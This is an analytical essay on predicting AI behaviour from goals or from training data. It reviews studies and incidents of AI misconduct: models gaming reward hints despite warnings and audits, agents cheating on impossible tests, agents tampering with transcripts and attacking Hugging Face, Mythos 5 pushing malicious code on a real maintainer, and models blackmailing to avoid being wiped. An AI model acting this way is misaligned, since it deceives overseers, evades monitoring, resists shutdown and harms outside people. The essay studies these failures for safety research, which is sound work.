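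In training, the goal stayed the same throughout each episode. The researchers then chose 500 simple tasks from the test set and made the episodes 50% longer. The agent had one goal for the first third of each episode and a different one for the rest. Its score on the second goal was almost exactly the same as when the researchers cleared its memory at the switch.

The agent could therefore adapt to a second goal, and its memory of the first did not prevent this. But its adapting is weak evidence that it had a goal in the sense that matters for prediction. Over hundreds of thousands of games, training had rewarded it for doing whatever its goal input specified, and after the switch its situation was much like ordinary training with the second goal. The goal account and the training-data account both predict that it will adapt, so the Bayes factor is close to 1.

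An agent with a lasting goal of its own might have done worse on this test, because it would have had a reason to finish what it started. The result shows that whoever supplies the goal can predict what the agent will try to do, but it doesn't show what the agent would pursue if nobody supplied one.

Stooke and colleagues could also tell from the agent's internal activity whether its goal was currently satisfied, with a balanced accuracy of at least 80 percent, even though the agent had to infer this from what it saw. This suggests the agent compared its goal with the scene. It doesn't show how the agent would act if its instructions differed from what was rewarded, which could not happen in XLand because the goal defined the reward.

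### An instruction and a hint that disagree

Language models can read about their own scoring, so researchers can give them an instruction that conflicts with a statement about reward. In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, the user asks for an even number, but a field in the prompt indicates that an odd number will earn the reward. The researchers measured how often the model gave an odd number, which they called the gaming rate.

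The researchers compared three versions of OpenAI's o3. Two were copies saved early and late in reinforcement learning that aimed only to improve the model's abilities. The third was the released version, which had also had safety training. The late copy followed the hint more often than the other two.

The study grew out of observations in OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026). During the same stretch of training, the model increasingly reasoned about how its answers would be graded or monitored, even when the task mentioned neither. Schoen and Nitishinskaya call this metagaming. Metagaming increased in tests of both ability and alignment, and the model also searched more often for a grading program among the files it could access.

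To test whether the model gave odd numbers simply because the hint was too conspicuous to ignore, the researchers changed the name of the field. During training, the model became more likely to follow the hint when the field was called a score or a grade, but it did not follow it when the field was called a cost or a loss. The cost and loss versions work like a usefulness control, because an odd number no longer brings anything good. So the model was not just producing whatever number the prompt drew attention to.

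The test with renamed fields can't distinguish avoiding the cost from obeying the user, because both mean giving an even number when odd numbers carry the cost. A better version would attach the cost to even numbers. A model that works out what is good for its score should then answer with an odd number, while one that only responds to encouraging words like "reward" should not.

The other variations tested how persistent the behavior was:

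- **Paraphrased instructions.** The wording had a large effect on the gaming rate, but the late copy still had the highest rate throughout.
- **A disguised hint.** The researchers wrote the hint in Brainfuck, a programming language notorious for being hard to read. By the end of training, the model could decode it by reasoning alone, and it then followed the hint.
- **Explicit warnings.** The researchers told the model, in increasingly strong terms, that they did not want it to use the hint and that doing so would be misaligned. The late copy still sometimes did.
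- **Announced audits.** A note gave the percentage of responses that would be checked against the user's instructions. The model responded somewhat to this figure, but it sometimes followed the hint even when a check was almost certain.
- **Human review.** Another note warned that a person would read the reasoning behind any response that broke the instructions. This did not reduce the late copy's rate to zero either. In some cases the model decided that the warning was a bluff, since there would be too many responses to review.

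The model worked to decode the disguised hint, as goal attribution would predict if the model wants reward. But an early copy may not be able to read Brainfuck, so an increase in this version could reflect greater ability as much as a stronger inclination.

Data-similarity prediction can also explain much of the pattern. Reinforcement learning rewards answers that satisfy a grader, so a model could learn to prioritize any information about what the grader checks. This would be harmless in most training tasks, because an answer that satisfies the grader also satisfies the user. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that the model rarely succeeded at reward hacking during this training, so it probably wasn't repeating a cheat that had often been rewarded. It could still have been applying a habit learned from honest uses of the same kind of information.

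Both accounts therefore predict that the late copy will follow a plainly labeled hint, but their predictions about the warnings differ more. The chance of an audit should affect the behavior of a model that weighs consequences, but it should have little effect on a habit triggered by scoring information. The model responded partially to the audit rate, which suggests that it weighs consequences to some extent, although a model can also learn from text that people behave better when someone is checking.

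### Is the model seeking reward?

In the discussion of the hint study, one of its authors and a commenter disagreed about what kind of motive it reveals, using the categories in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*. *Fitness-Seekers* keeps Mallen and Shlegeris's distinction between a reward-seeker, which pursues reward in the current episode for its own sake, and a schemer, which pursues it only as a means. It adds the influence-seeker, which aims to be the system that gets deployed and will give up reward if that helps.

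Redwood Research also describes what it calls honest tests. In one, developers truthfully offer an AI system control of its own training inside a sealed environment and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A pure reward-seeker should take the offer even if the developers would then not deploy it, because it seeks only reward in the current episode. A schemer should decline to avoid revealing itself.

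The commenter argued that the hint study works like an honest test. Only something close to a reward-seeker would reveal its misalignment by following the hint so openly. A schemer or an influence-seeker would have a good reason not to do so, since developers can find ways to train out such simple cheating.

The author replied that nobody can yet tell what the model is, for three main reasons:

1. Following the hint may have cost the model nothing. It had not yet had any training that rewarded looking aligned, and developers don't usually delay a release or retrain a model heavily over such a small offense. A schemer could know this and take the reward.
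2. The model often didn't seem to accept that it was revealing anything. In its reasoning, it persuaded itself that nobody would catch it, or that the developers secretly wanted it to use the hint.
3. A model might first seek reward for the sake of a long-term aim and then come to rely on reward-seeking as a rule of thumb. It would no longer need to think about the aim in each task, so its behavior and reasoning would look like a reward-seeker's.

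The commenter still thought that following the hint would be a very bad idea for a coherent schemer, even one with untidy reasoning. The commenter and the author also disagreed about why the released o3 followed the hint less. The commenter thought safety training had mostly removed the behavior for the right reasons, while the author thought the model had partly learned to recognize traps. The author offered to bet on this but had not yet run the experiment that would test it.

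A third possibility is that the model wasn't seeking reward in either sense. A comment in the LessWrong discussion of *Metagaming matters* suggests that the model starts with an inclination toward some action, acquired in capabilities training, and then looks for a way to interpret that action as what the developers wanted. The inclination would then predict the model's choice better than the goal that appears in its reasoning, which is close to predicting behavior from similarity to the training data.

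The author's first and third arguments seem strong enough to show that a model that cheats openly is not necessarily a pure reward-seeker. They also make scheming harder to test, because a schemer that follows a rule of thumb and sees no downside to small offenses would behave just like a reward-seeker in this task. To tell them apart, researchers would need a situation where taking the reward clearly damages any long-term aim and the model believes this. The hint study can't easily create one. According to the study, researchers could not simply write that an odd number means shutdown and assume that the model would act as if this were true.

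Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe another test that instead changes the consequences of a score. In one version of a set of questions, the model learns that scoring above a threshold will block its deployment, and in the other, that scoring below the same threshold will. Over training, the model reasoned more and more about being evaluated, but only in the first version, where it had an incentive to do badly on purpose. So its reasoning depended on what a score would lead to, though this doesn't show its motive. Across several alignment tests, such reasoning increased while the rate of misaligned actions stayed high or rose.

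### Changing beliefs without using the prompt

If a model doubts what its prompt says about reward, its answers may show how it handles suspicious prompts more than what it pursues. Højmark and colleagues had this problem when comparing early and late copies from the same o3 training run. They used five tests, most of which stated the grader's preference in the prompt. In one, for example, the user wanted an even number and the grader an odd one. The early copy followed the grader more in two tests, the late copy did in two, and they tied in the other. Sometimes a model decided that the statement was a trap and chose against the grader. The late copy was also worse at following instructions in general, which would make it less responsive to any statement in a prompt.

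The researchers got a clearer result by fine-tuning copies on invented documents about what graders prefer, as they had done with the reward-hacking models. This changes the weights but doesn't reward any behavior in the task. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

The test was a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The late copy broke its promise in 87 percent of runs when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing, and in 9 percent when they said it rewarded honesty. The early copy's rates were 40 and 24 percent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points over training. A second task, which gave the model an incentive to falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

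This is better evidence than the hint study that beliefs about reward affect behavior, because the model saw no suspicious statement. A model that followed its developers' wishes would have moved in the opposite direction. The documents described situations quite similar to the test, so the model may have learned something specific to blocked tasks. But both copies trained on the same kinds of documents, so this alone doesn't explain why the late copy responded so much more. Højmark and colleagues considered whether the late copy was simply better at absorbing the documents and concluded that this did not account for the change. They count a model as reward-seeking whether it wants reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, so their results don't settle the dispute about motive either.

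### Copying a cheat that failed

An agent in a team can learn what earns reward by seeing what happened to its teammates. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used this to test what makes cheating spread, in 17 preregistered experiments with more than 20,000 agents. The tasks came from ImpossibleBench. Each problem had one faulty test that every correct solution failed, and the instructions forbade agents to write code just to pass it. An honest agent could submit a correct solution anyway or report the fault.

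Agents working in teams could open a shared record of their teammates' code, usually with each submission labeled as accepted or rejected. The table gives results for one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. They come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| An empty record | 6% |
| No record, but a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
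| Honest code from six teammates, all of which failed the faulty test | 14% |
| A teammate's cheat, labeled accepted | 96% |
| The same cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the teammate | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The reversal lowered cheating by 28 percentage points, so the label mattered, but most agents still cheated. This result falls between the predictions for two kinds of agent. An agent that pursued only acceptance would have little reason to use a method that had just been overturned and penalized, while one that copied whatever its teammates did would ignore the labels.

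The cheat also showed agents how to pass a test that no honest solution could pass, so the rest was not necessarily imitation. Vaid offers this information as one explanation, alongside the idea that an accepted cheat acts as permission. Agents could run the visible tests themselves, so one aiming to pass them could see that the method worked, whatever had happened to the teammate who used it.

The 34 percent figure is especially hard to interpret because all 172 workers in that experiment saw the cheat, leaving no matched group that saw an empty record. In other experiments, agents that had seen no cheat broke the rule 0 to 44 percent of the time, depending on what they knew about acceptance.

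Some other results do point to imitation. In one comparison, agents copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases, but copied cheats written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84, though the record labeled both as accepted. All 84 agents copied a cheat when it was shown as a teammate's work, while 72 did when the same cheat was shown as their own earlier attempt. If agents cared only about what would be accepted, who wrote the cheat should have made little difference.

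Other results are difficult to explain by imitation. The sentence about acceptance raised cheating without showing the agents anything to copy, although the comparison wasn't perfectly matched, because the agents that read it worked alone and the others worked in teams. Cheating also rose from 0 to 14 percent when agents saw six honest teammates fail, even though the only code they could imitate was honest. Both results would be expected if agents were partly trying to get their work accepted. Results also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

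Even where agents imitated, they imitated their prompts rather than their training data. Their weights stayed fixed, and the effect mostly disappeared when the context was removed. When a second problem came in the same conversation, agents cheated on it 70 percent of the time if they had seen an accepted cheat and 32 percent of the time if their first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 percent, respectively.

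Copying a teammate therefore doesn't by itself support data-similarity prediction. Someone using that method would have to say in advance that training had taught the model to reuse working code or follow its teammates, and explain why Claude Opus 5.5 did neither. Someone who knew only the training data, and not the contents of the shared record, could not have predicted whether a particular agent would cheat.

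Experimenters could test whether agents imitate their teammates or pursue acceptance by using choices that break no rule and reveal no useful trick, such as the neutral coding styles in the study by Højmark and colleagues. Agents would see a record of several teammates using one style and having their work rejected, and would read one sentence stating that the grader accepts only the other style. Agents that imitate should use the style in the record, and agents that pursue acceptance should use the other.

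## Incidents investigated after the fact

Incidents put AI systems in situations nobody designed, unlike planned tests, where researchers think of the choices in advance. Some incidents involve hundreds of agents working for days and affect real people. Two incidents in July 2026 gave investigators far richer records of behavior than any benchmark.

An incident has no comparison condition, meaning a matched case that differs in one respect, and no known base rate. After Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) identified four cases in which its models gained unauthorized access to outside systems, the company searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. But four in 481 million doesn't measure how likely a model is to do this when it can, because only 9.2 million transcripts showed enough signs of internet access to need a closer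 look.

Third, these incidents lack a prediction made beforehand. Suppose an observer would have considered ten goals equally likely before an incident, and the incident had a probability of 0.5 under one of them and close to zero under the rest. Its probability under the goal account was then about 0.05. Picking out that one goal afterward and using 0.5 instead inflates the account's Bayes factor tenfold. Searching the training data afterward for something similar inflates the Bayes factor for the training-data account in the same way.

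### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In the first incident, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. Each agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves success. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but about 1,200 of them communicated on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main model involved was an internal prototype not intended for release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

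The agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks, so the incident started as an accidental case of obstacle insertion.

The first explanation of the attack attributed the wrong goal to the agents. According to The Decoder's summary of OpenAI's early report, they broke in to steal solutions to the benchmark. Investigators from the evaluation organization METR and from Redwood Research then examined more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. They concluded in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the main motive seemed to be learning how the scorer worked.

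The agents had little need to steal answers, because within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags themselves. But they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. They hoped records of other runs on Hugging Face would show how the scorer worked. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

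Both the agents' words and their actions support this interpretation. Agents sometimes warned newcomers not to look at the flag for their own task, because they thought having it in their transcript would count against them. Agents seeking answers would have had no reason to give this warning.

### What each account would have predicted

Goal attribution would predict much of what the agents did if an observer knew that they wanted a passing score and that they falsely believed the scorer would check their methods. They held back the flags, studied the scorer and looked for ways to alter the records of their actions. An observer who knew only the goal would have expected them to submit the flags at once. Knowing the goal was also not enough to predict which of two treatments the medical system would choose.

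Wanting to pass their own task doesn't explain why some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances but give the group information. Many had little left to lose, because they were running out of budget or thought they were already disqualified, but that alone doesn't explain why they helped. METR attributes it partly to a general inclination to help their "peers". An observer would have needed to propose this second goal in advance to predict the behavior.

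Someone predicting from training data would have had other clues. OpenAI has disclosed that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. If doing so ever raised their scores, training would have strengthened the habit, and the agents' eagerness to join in July would be unsurprising. An earlier OpenAI model had also begun to search for grading programs during training. But METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded how the behavior arose in training, so the investigation couldn't determine how strongly the data predicted it.

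At least a fifth of the agents that METR studied showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, yet they seemed unconcerned about their written reasoning, which a scorer with full access could also have read. This fits the data account particularly well. METR suggests that the agents may have learned not to worry about their reasoning during reinforcement learning, since OpenAI tries to avoid training on it. But they may instead have believed, from the benchmark's paper or general knowledge, that scorers don't read reasoning.

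The large number of agents adds less evidence than it seems to. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent soon joined in. They were reading the same messages, and agents in Vaid's experiments readily copied one another, so these were far from 533 independent trials. METR also studied only agents that had used the board and had no comparison group of agents that never found it.

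### What the agents' reasoning can settle

If an observer attributes a goal to the agents, their reasoning is good evidence about which one. It revealed the false belief about scoring, and to an observer unaware of that belief, the attack looks like theft of answers. It also showed that agents recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task, so ignorance of the rules can't explain why they joined.

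The reason a model writes for joining a group effort is weak evidence about whether a goal or a habit produced the behavior. A model already inclined to join can write a sensible reason for doing so, and it would write the same words if the reason had led it to join. To tell which happened, investigators would have to change the reason and see whether the behavior changed. METR could not do this with the main model, which OpenAI said was unavailable even to its own researchers.

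The investigators had so much text to read that they had to delegate much of it to AI agents, which were often unreliable. About 7 percent of the transcripts also contained results that the agents under investigation had falsified, apparently as small tests of their methods.

The Decoder reports that since the incident, METR has urged companies to investigate the motives behind serious misbehavior and how training and deployment conditions produced them. Answering both questions would connect the goal-based and training-based explanations, but the second requires training records that METR did not have in this case.

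### Claude Mythos 5 in a UK test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) could investigate the second incident further because it could still run the model. It had given seven models a cybersecurity challenge to retrieve a flag from a simulated network, with internet access on and the developers' cyber safeguards off. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. The other six models together did so in 1 of 79 runs.

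In the worst incident, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI had not anticipated behavior this severe, but afterward attributed it to the agent's persistence in pursuing the goal of completing its task. In some runs, a faulty prompt had made the challenge seem impossible to solve within the rules. But the agent also acted this way in some runs with the correct instructions, so the faulty prompt can't fully explain the behavior.

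### Replaying the incident with different facts

During the incident, Mythos 5 called the people it targeted "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. If it attacked them because it thought they were simulated, correcting that belief should have stopped it. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, October 2026) introduced experiments on this question, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes them in full.

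When a task outgrows the amount of text a model can handle, the model continues from a summary of its earlier work. The researchers used this to replay the incident:

1. They took the transcript from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, and had the model's earlier work summarized.
2. They replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones, then made up to 16 further edits. These indicated, for example, that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise and that the attack would have real consequences.
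3. They let one copy of the model continue the task from the edited summary. Another AI system made up the results of its actions, so nothing reached the internet.
4. They asked other copies direct questions about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

The researchers ran the task 25 times with each even number of edits from 0 to 16. The attack rate did not fall as the edits increased, and with all 16 in place, Mythos 5 continued in every run. The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing. But once about four edits were in place, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope.

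The unedited summary provides the comparison that the original incident lacked. The extra facts did not change the attack rate, so the attack can't be explained by a mistaken belief those facts would correct. If Mythos 5 took in the extra facts, the result is also evidence that it did not have the goal of finishing the task without harming outsiders.

Its answers to the direct questions suggest that it did, at least at first. But as the attack went on, copies questioned after each step increasingly said that the maintainer was simulated. Another model reviewed the results of the agent's actions and judged that in 18 of 25 runs they were evidence that the maintainer was real. Järviniemi and colleagues also identified 15 kinds of invalid argument that the models used, always to argue that the maintainer was simulated. In one, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project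 contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human developers use such files.

The researchers call this motivated reasoning. It makes goal-based prediction harder, because what the model seemed to believe depended on when the observer asked.

### Knowing that an attack is harmful

Other models besides Mythos 5 also showed a gap between their answers and their actions. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm a real person. Only three showed a clear gap when the question was simply whether the maintainer was real.

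Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. Similarity to the training data predicts this if the alignment training consisted largely of short exchanges, but they had no access to the training records needed to check. An agent that cared more about the flag than about the maintainer could also admit that an attack was harmful and continue it, so the difference between the agent's answers and its actions does not strongly favor either account.

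A change in instructions had a far larger effect. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the 16 edits, Mythos 5 continued in only 3 of 25 runs, down from 25 of 25. One of the 16 edits had already stated that the maintainers were outside the authorized targets, so much of the information was not new. The model may have responded mainly to how prominent and direct the prohibition was, much as a reminder reduced shortcuts in *Instrumental Choices*. Such a response would fit both a learned habit of obeying explicit commands and a goal of finishing the task without doing anything the instructions clearly forbid.

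### From one transcript to many scenarios

All 25 replays began from the same transcript, in which the attack was already under way. They test whether a model will stop an attack rather than whether it would start one, and they all share the peculiarities of that one situation.

Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated challenges that began with a summary of failed attempts rather than an attack in progress. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60 percent of runs, compared with 8 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and none for Claude Opus 5.5. When Mythos 5 stopped short, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, while some other models mainly cited harm or the limits of the task. These rates apply only to simulated cybersecurity challenges, and the newer Anthropic models also recognized more often that they were being tested.

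Researchers can also use an incident to test the next model. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes running Astra through such simulations before OpenAI released it. Astra attempted to deliver malicious code in 32 percent of runs, compared with 7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Astra correctly stated in 89 percent of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it might behave differently against real targets.

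### Replays that would separate the accounts

Changing whether the maintainer is real tests whether a model cares about harm, but a single-minded pursuit of the flag and a trained routine both predict that the attack will continue. Other changes would make their predictions differ:

| Change to the replay | If the model is pursuing the flag | If it is following a routine from cybersecurity training |
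|---|---|---|
| The attack can no longer lead to the flag | It should stop | It should mostly continue |
| An easy, permitted route to the flag opens | It should switch | It should switch only if training taught it to |
| The task has the same structure but lies outside cybersecurity | It should take harmful routes about as often, if it is equally able | It should take them much less often |

The first change would be to add a control for whether the attack is useful. One of the 16 edits came close to this, with a statement that nothing in the target network used the project's software and so the attack "doesn't reach the flag". Mythos 5 continued anyway, which is some evidence that it wasn't simply pursuing the flag. But that edit was made together with 15 others, and the summary still listed the attack among its next steps. The model also said more often, as the attack went on, that the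 attack would help with the task.

A better-controlled replay would change only whether the attack was useful, remove the attack from the list of next steps in both versions, and ask separate copies of the model whether the attack could still work. If Mythos 5 kept attacking even though the copies consistently said the attack could not reach the flag, its training would probably predict its behavior better than the goal of getting the flag. Telling the model that it had already submitted the correct flag would be less informative. Training on such challenges probably ends at that point, so both the training and the goal would predict that the model stops.

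Researchers could also rerun Mythos 5 from a point in the transcript before the first unsanctioned step. If it rarely started an attack from there but nearly always continued one already under way, the plan in its summary would explain much of its persistence.

The most useful replay of the Hugging Face incident would correct the agents' false belief. One group would learn that the scorer checks only the flag, while a matched group would learn that it also checks how the agent obtained the flag. Agents that wanted a passing score should submit the flag in the first group and keep studying the scorer in the second. Agents with a trained habit of investigating scorers should keep doing so in both groups. OpenAI would have to make the prototype available again, and each agent would have to run without access to the others' messages, so that one agent's choice did not determine what the others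 did.

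## When the model has already read about the situation

A replay can show which facts a language model responds to, but not where it learned to respond that way. Before its later training, the model was pretrained on novels, safety papers and forum posts about machines that resist shutdown, deceive their makers and seek power. An action that never appeared in the later training may therefore have been described in the pretraining text, which makes the action much weaker evidence of a goal.

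Suppose a model threatens someone to avoid being replaced. Beforehand, an observer who thought the model's goal was to stay in operation gave this behavior a probability of 0.5. A forecaster who looked only at the training after pretraining, and found nothing similar there, gave it 0.02. The Bayes factor is then 25 in favor of the goal. A forecaster who also considered the pretraining text might have given it 0.4, which would reduce the factor to 1.25.

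### Blackmail at a fictional company

The best-known example comes from *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic. In one version of its main scenario, an AI system that handles a company's email has the goal of serving American interests. It reads that Kyle, the person in charge, is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Fortune (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail 96 percent of the time, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 79 percent.

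Goal attribution explains this easily. The model can't serve American interests if it is wiped, and knowing about the affair gives it leverage over someone who can stop the wipe. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's later account of the behavior, reports that models that chose blackmail often gave this argument in their reasoning.

But the scenario also resembles the opening of a thriller, in which a machine faces destruction and has just discovered a damaging secret about the person responsible. A model that had only learned how such stories continue would blackmail Kyle too, so the high blackmail rates do little to show whether goals or training data better predict the behavior.

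However, reading such stories is not enough to produce the behavior. *TrustMI* (2026) includes a version of the blackmail test in which six open models were given an explicit goal and threatened with replacement. Before the researchers intervened, Qwen 3.5 27B took the harmful action in 76 percent of runs and the other five models never did, although all six had presumably read plenty of fiction about AI. The samples were small, so the true rates for those five could be as high as about 13 percent. Some of the five may also not have noticed that the affair gave them leverage.

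### Where Anthropic thinks the blackmail came from

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations: Anthropic's safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behavior, bad habits might have spread from other parts of later training, or the safety training might have had gaps, so that the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. They think the gaps were largely responsible, because nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. In a public statement quoted by Euronews (2026), Anthropic said the original source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil".

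In a related test, where the model could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude. The name doesn't change what sabotage would achieve, so someone who inferred the system's goal from its instructions would not have predicted the difference. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that under another name the model drifts away from the character that safety training shaped.

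Training models on invented stories about AI systems that behave well also reduced misbehavior, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail. A larger set of stories, combined with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. This shows that text can change the behavior, but not that sinister stories caused it.

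Another result counts against predicting a model's behavior from the surface similarity between its training data and the test. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations much like those in the tests. This lowered the average rate of misbehavior across three tests only from 22 to 15 percent. The rate fell to about 3 percent when the examples included more reasoning about ethics and values. Training on conversations in which a user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice worked as well as the best closely matched examples, with one twenty-eighth as much text.

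Similarity to the training scenarios still affected how far the improvement spread. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone after training on scenarios built like the test, but in situations very different from those scenarios, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with the newer methods.

### Changing what a model reads

To test whether writing about AI causes misbehavior, researchers have to change that writing before the model learns from it. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, did this with models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they removed most discussion of AI, which cut about 9 percent of the text. They trained other models on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the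 total, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well in high-stakes situations.

The researchers then asked each model to choose between two options for what an AI should do in each of 4,174 scenarios. The harmful option always offered something useful for many goals, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The synthetic documents covered only 2,671 of the scenarios. The table shows how often the models chose the harmful option. It includes a model trained on the documents about bad behavior only in an extra stage at the end of pretraining.

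| What the model read | Covered scenarios | Other scenarios | Covered scenarios, after later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Added documents about bad behavior, throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Added documents about bad behavior, only at the end | 74% | 68% | 46% |
| Added documents about good behavior, throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% |

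The options and their consequences were the same for every model, so the large differences must come from the training text. The effect of removing discussion of AI is less certain. Tice and colleagues presented every pair of options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score 50 percent. The model trained on ordinary text had the strongest tendency to choose by position, so some of its 45 percent score may reflect that tendency rather than a preference for harm.

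The last column also suggests that reading about bad AI does not always make a model behave worse. All the models went through the same later training, which included ordinary safety examples. Afterward, the model that had read about bad AI behavior throughout pretraining chose the harmful option less often than the model that had read ordinary text. Only the models that read such documents late ended up worse. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behavior easier to target in later training.

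OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* followed up this work. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. According to the summary of OpenAI's results in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), the effects tended to disappear when the models were later trained to reason, and there was no clear improvement on more realistic tests.

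Tice and colleagues' models were too small for such tests, so the models only chose between written answers. The documents that worked best also described situations very close to those in the questions. Adding long stories about kind and loyal AI companions instead improved the models much less. Fiction did help in Anthropic's experiments, which used larger models and different stories, so it is unclear how much of an AI system's behavior comes from fiction in particular.

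### A character learned from text

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a general account of how a model's reading could shape its behavior. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict what many characters would write, including real people, fictional villains and AI systems. Later training refines one of these characters, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with it.

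On this account, each training example is evidence about what kind of character the Assistant is. Slipping insecure code into an answer suggests someone malicious or careless, which would explain why models trained on such code also praise Nazis. If the user asks for insecure code, the same answer suggests only someone who follows instructions, and models trained on these requested examples do not become broadly misaligned.

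Marks and colleagues also give an example of a goal that almost certainly came from text. They started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with half a sentence about hiding a secret goal, and the model finished the sentence by giving the goal as making paperclips. Later training very probably never rewarded an interest in paperclips, but they are a standard example in writing about dangerous AI. An observer who took the statement at face value would predict that Claude would divert resources to paperclips whenever it could, and would probably be wrong.

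The persona selection model combines goal attribution with data-similarity prediction. A forecaster uses the training data to work out which character the AI has learned, then uses that character's goals and traits to predict what the AI will do. In Brown and Young's simulation of maze agents, training history similarly predicted the agents' values, which in turn predicted their choices.

A character's goals may not be enough to predict its behavior, though, because characters also act out of spite, loyalty or panic. Marks and colleagues consider the possibility that a model follows a plot common in stories, such as one where a helpful Assistant becomes corrupt without ever planning to. In that case, a forecaster would predict the model's behavior better from the genre than from the Assistant's goals.

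Marks and colleagues are also unsure whether all of an AI system's goals belong to the Assistant. In one experiment, they wrote the start of a user's message, which promised Claude Sonnet 4.5 a task it likes if a coin landed heads and a task it dislikes if the coin landed tails. When the model continued the message, it gave heads a probability of 88 percent and tails 1 percent. The pretrained model it was built from typically gave the two about equal odds. The Assistant's preferences had affected text that the Assistant wasn't supposed to be writing. This could mean that the network has preferences of its own, or just that the Assistant's traits carry over to other characters.

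Other experiments offer some support for the idea that characters form during pretraining. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that internal patterns associated with character traits appeared early in the pretraining of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model and remained stable. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues inserted short first-person reflections on values into about 10 percent of the pretraining documents for small models. Models trained on these reflections from the start made fewer risky choices in moral dilemmas that the training had never targeted, while models trained on them only at the end of pretraining showed no such improvement.

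That seems to conflict with Tice and colleagues' finding that documents added late in training had large effects. But their documents were much closer to the test questions. Late training on documents may be enough to teach a model what an AI does in the situations they describe, but not to give it values that carry over to other situations.

The persona selection model is also easy to fit to a result afterward, because the pretraining text contains a character to match almost any behavior. It yields a testable prediction only if the forecaster names the character before seeing what the AI does.

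### Knowing how to blackmail and having a reason to

Someone who attributes the behavior to a goal can reply that knowing about an action is not a reason to take it. Readers of crime novels know how blackmail works, and very few of them blackmail anyone. The pretraining text also contains employees who accept dismissal and machines that let people switch them off. Something has to make blackmail more likely than these other continuations, and a goal of preventing the wipe would do so.

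This reply works against a forecaster who says only that blackmail appears in the training text, because almost every other action does too. It works less well against a forecaster who considers the context in which blackmail appears. Fictional characters tend to blackmail people when someone threatens them and they have discovered a secret, and the author usually explains what they hope to gain. A model could learn this whole pattern, including the explanation.

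Such a model would blackmail Kyle more often when he threatened to wipe it, just as a model with a goal would. Removing the threat therefore can't show which account is right, because it takes away both the reason for the blackmail and the cue for it.

### Training without the text

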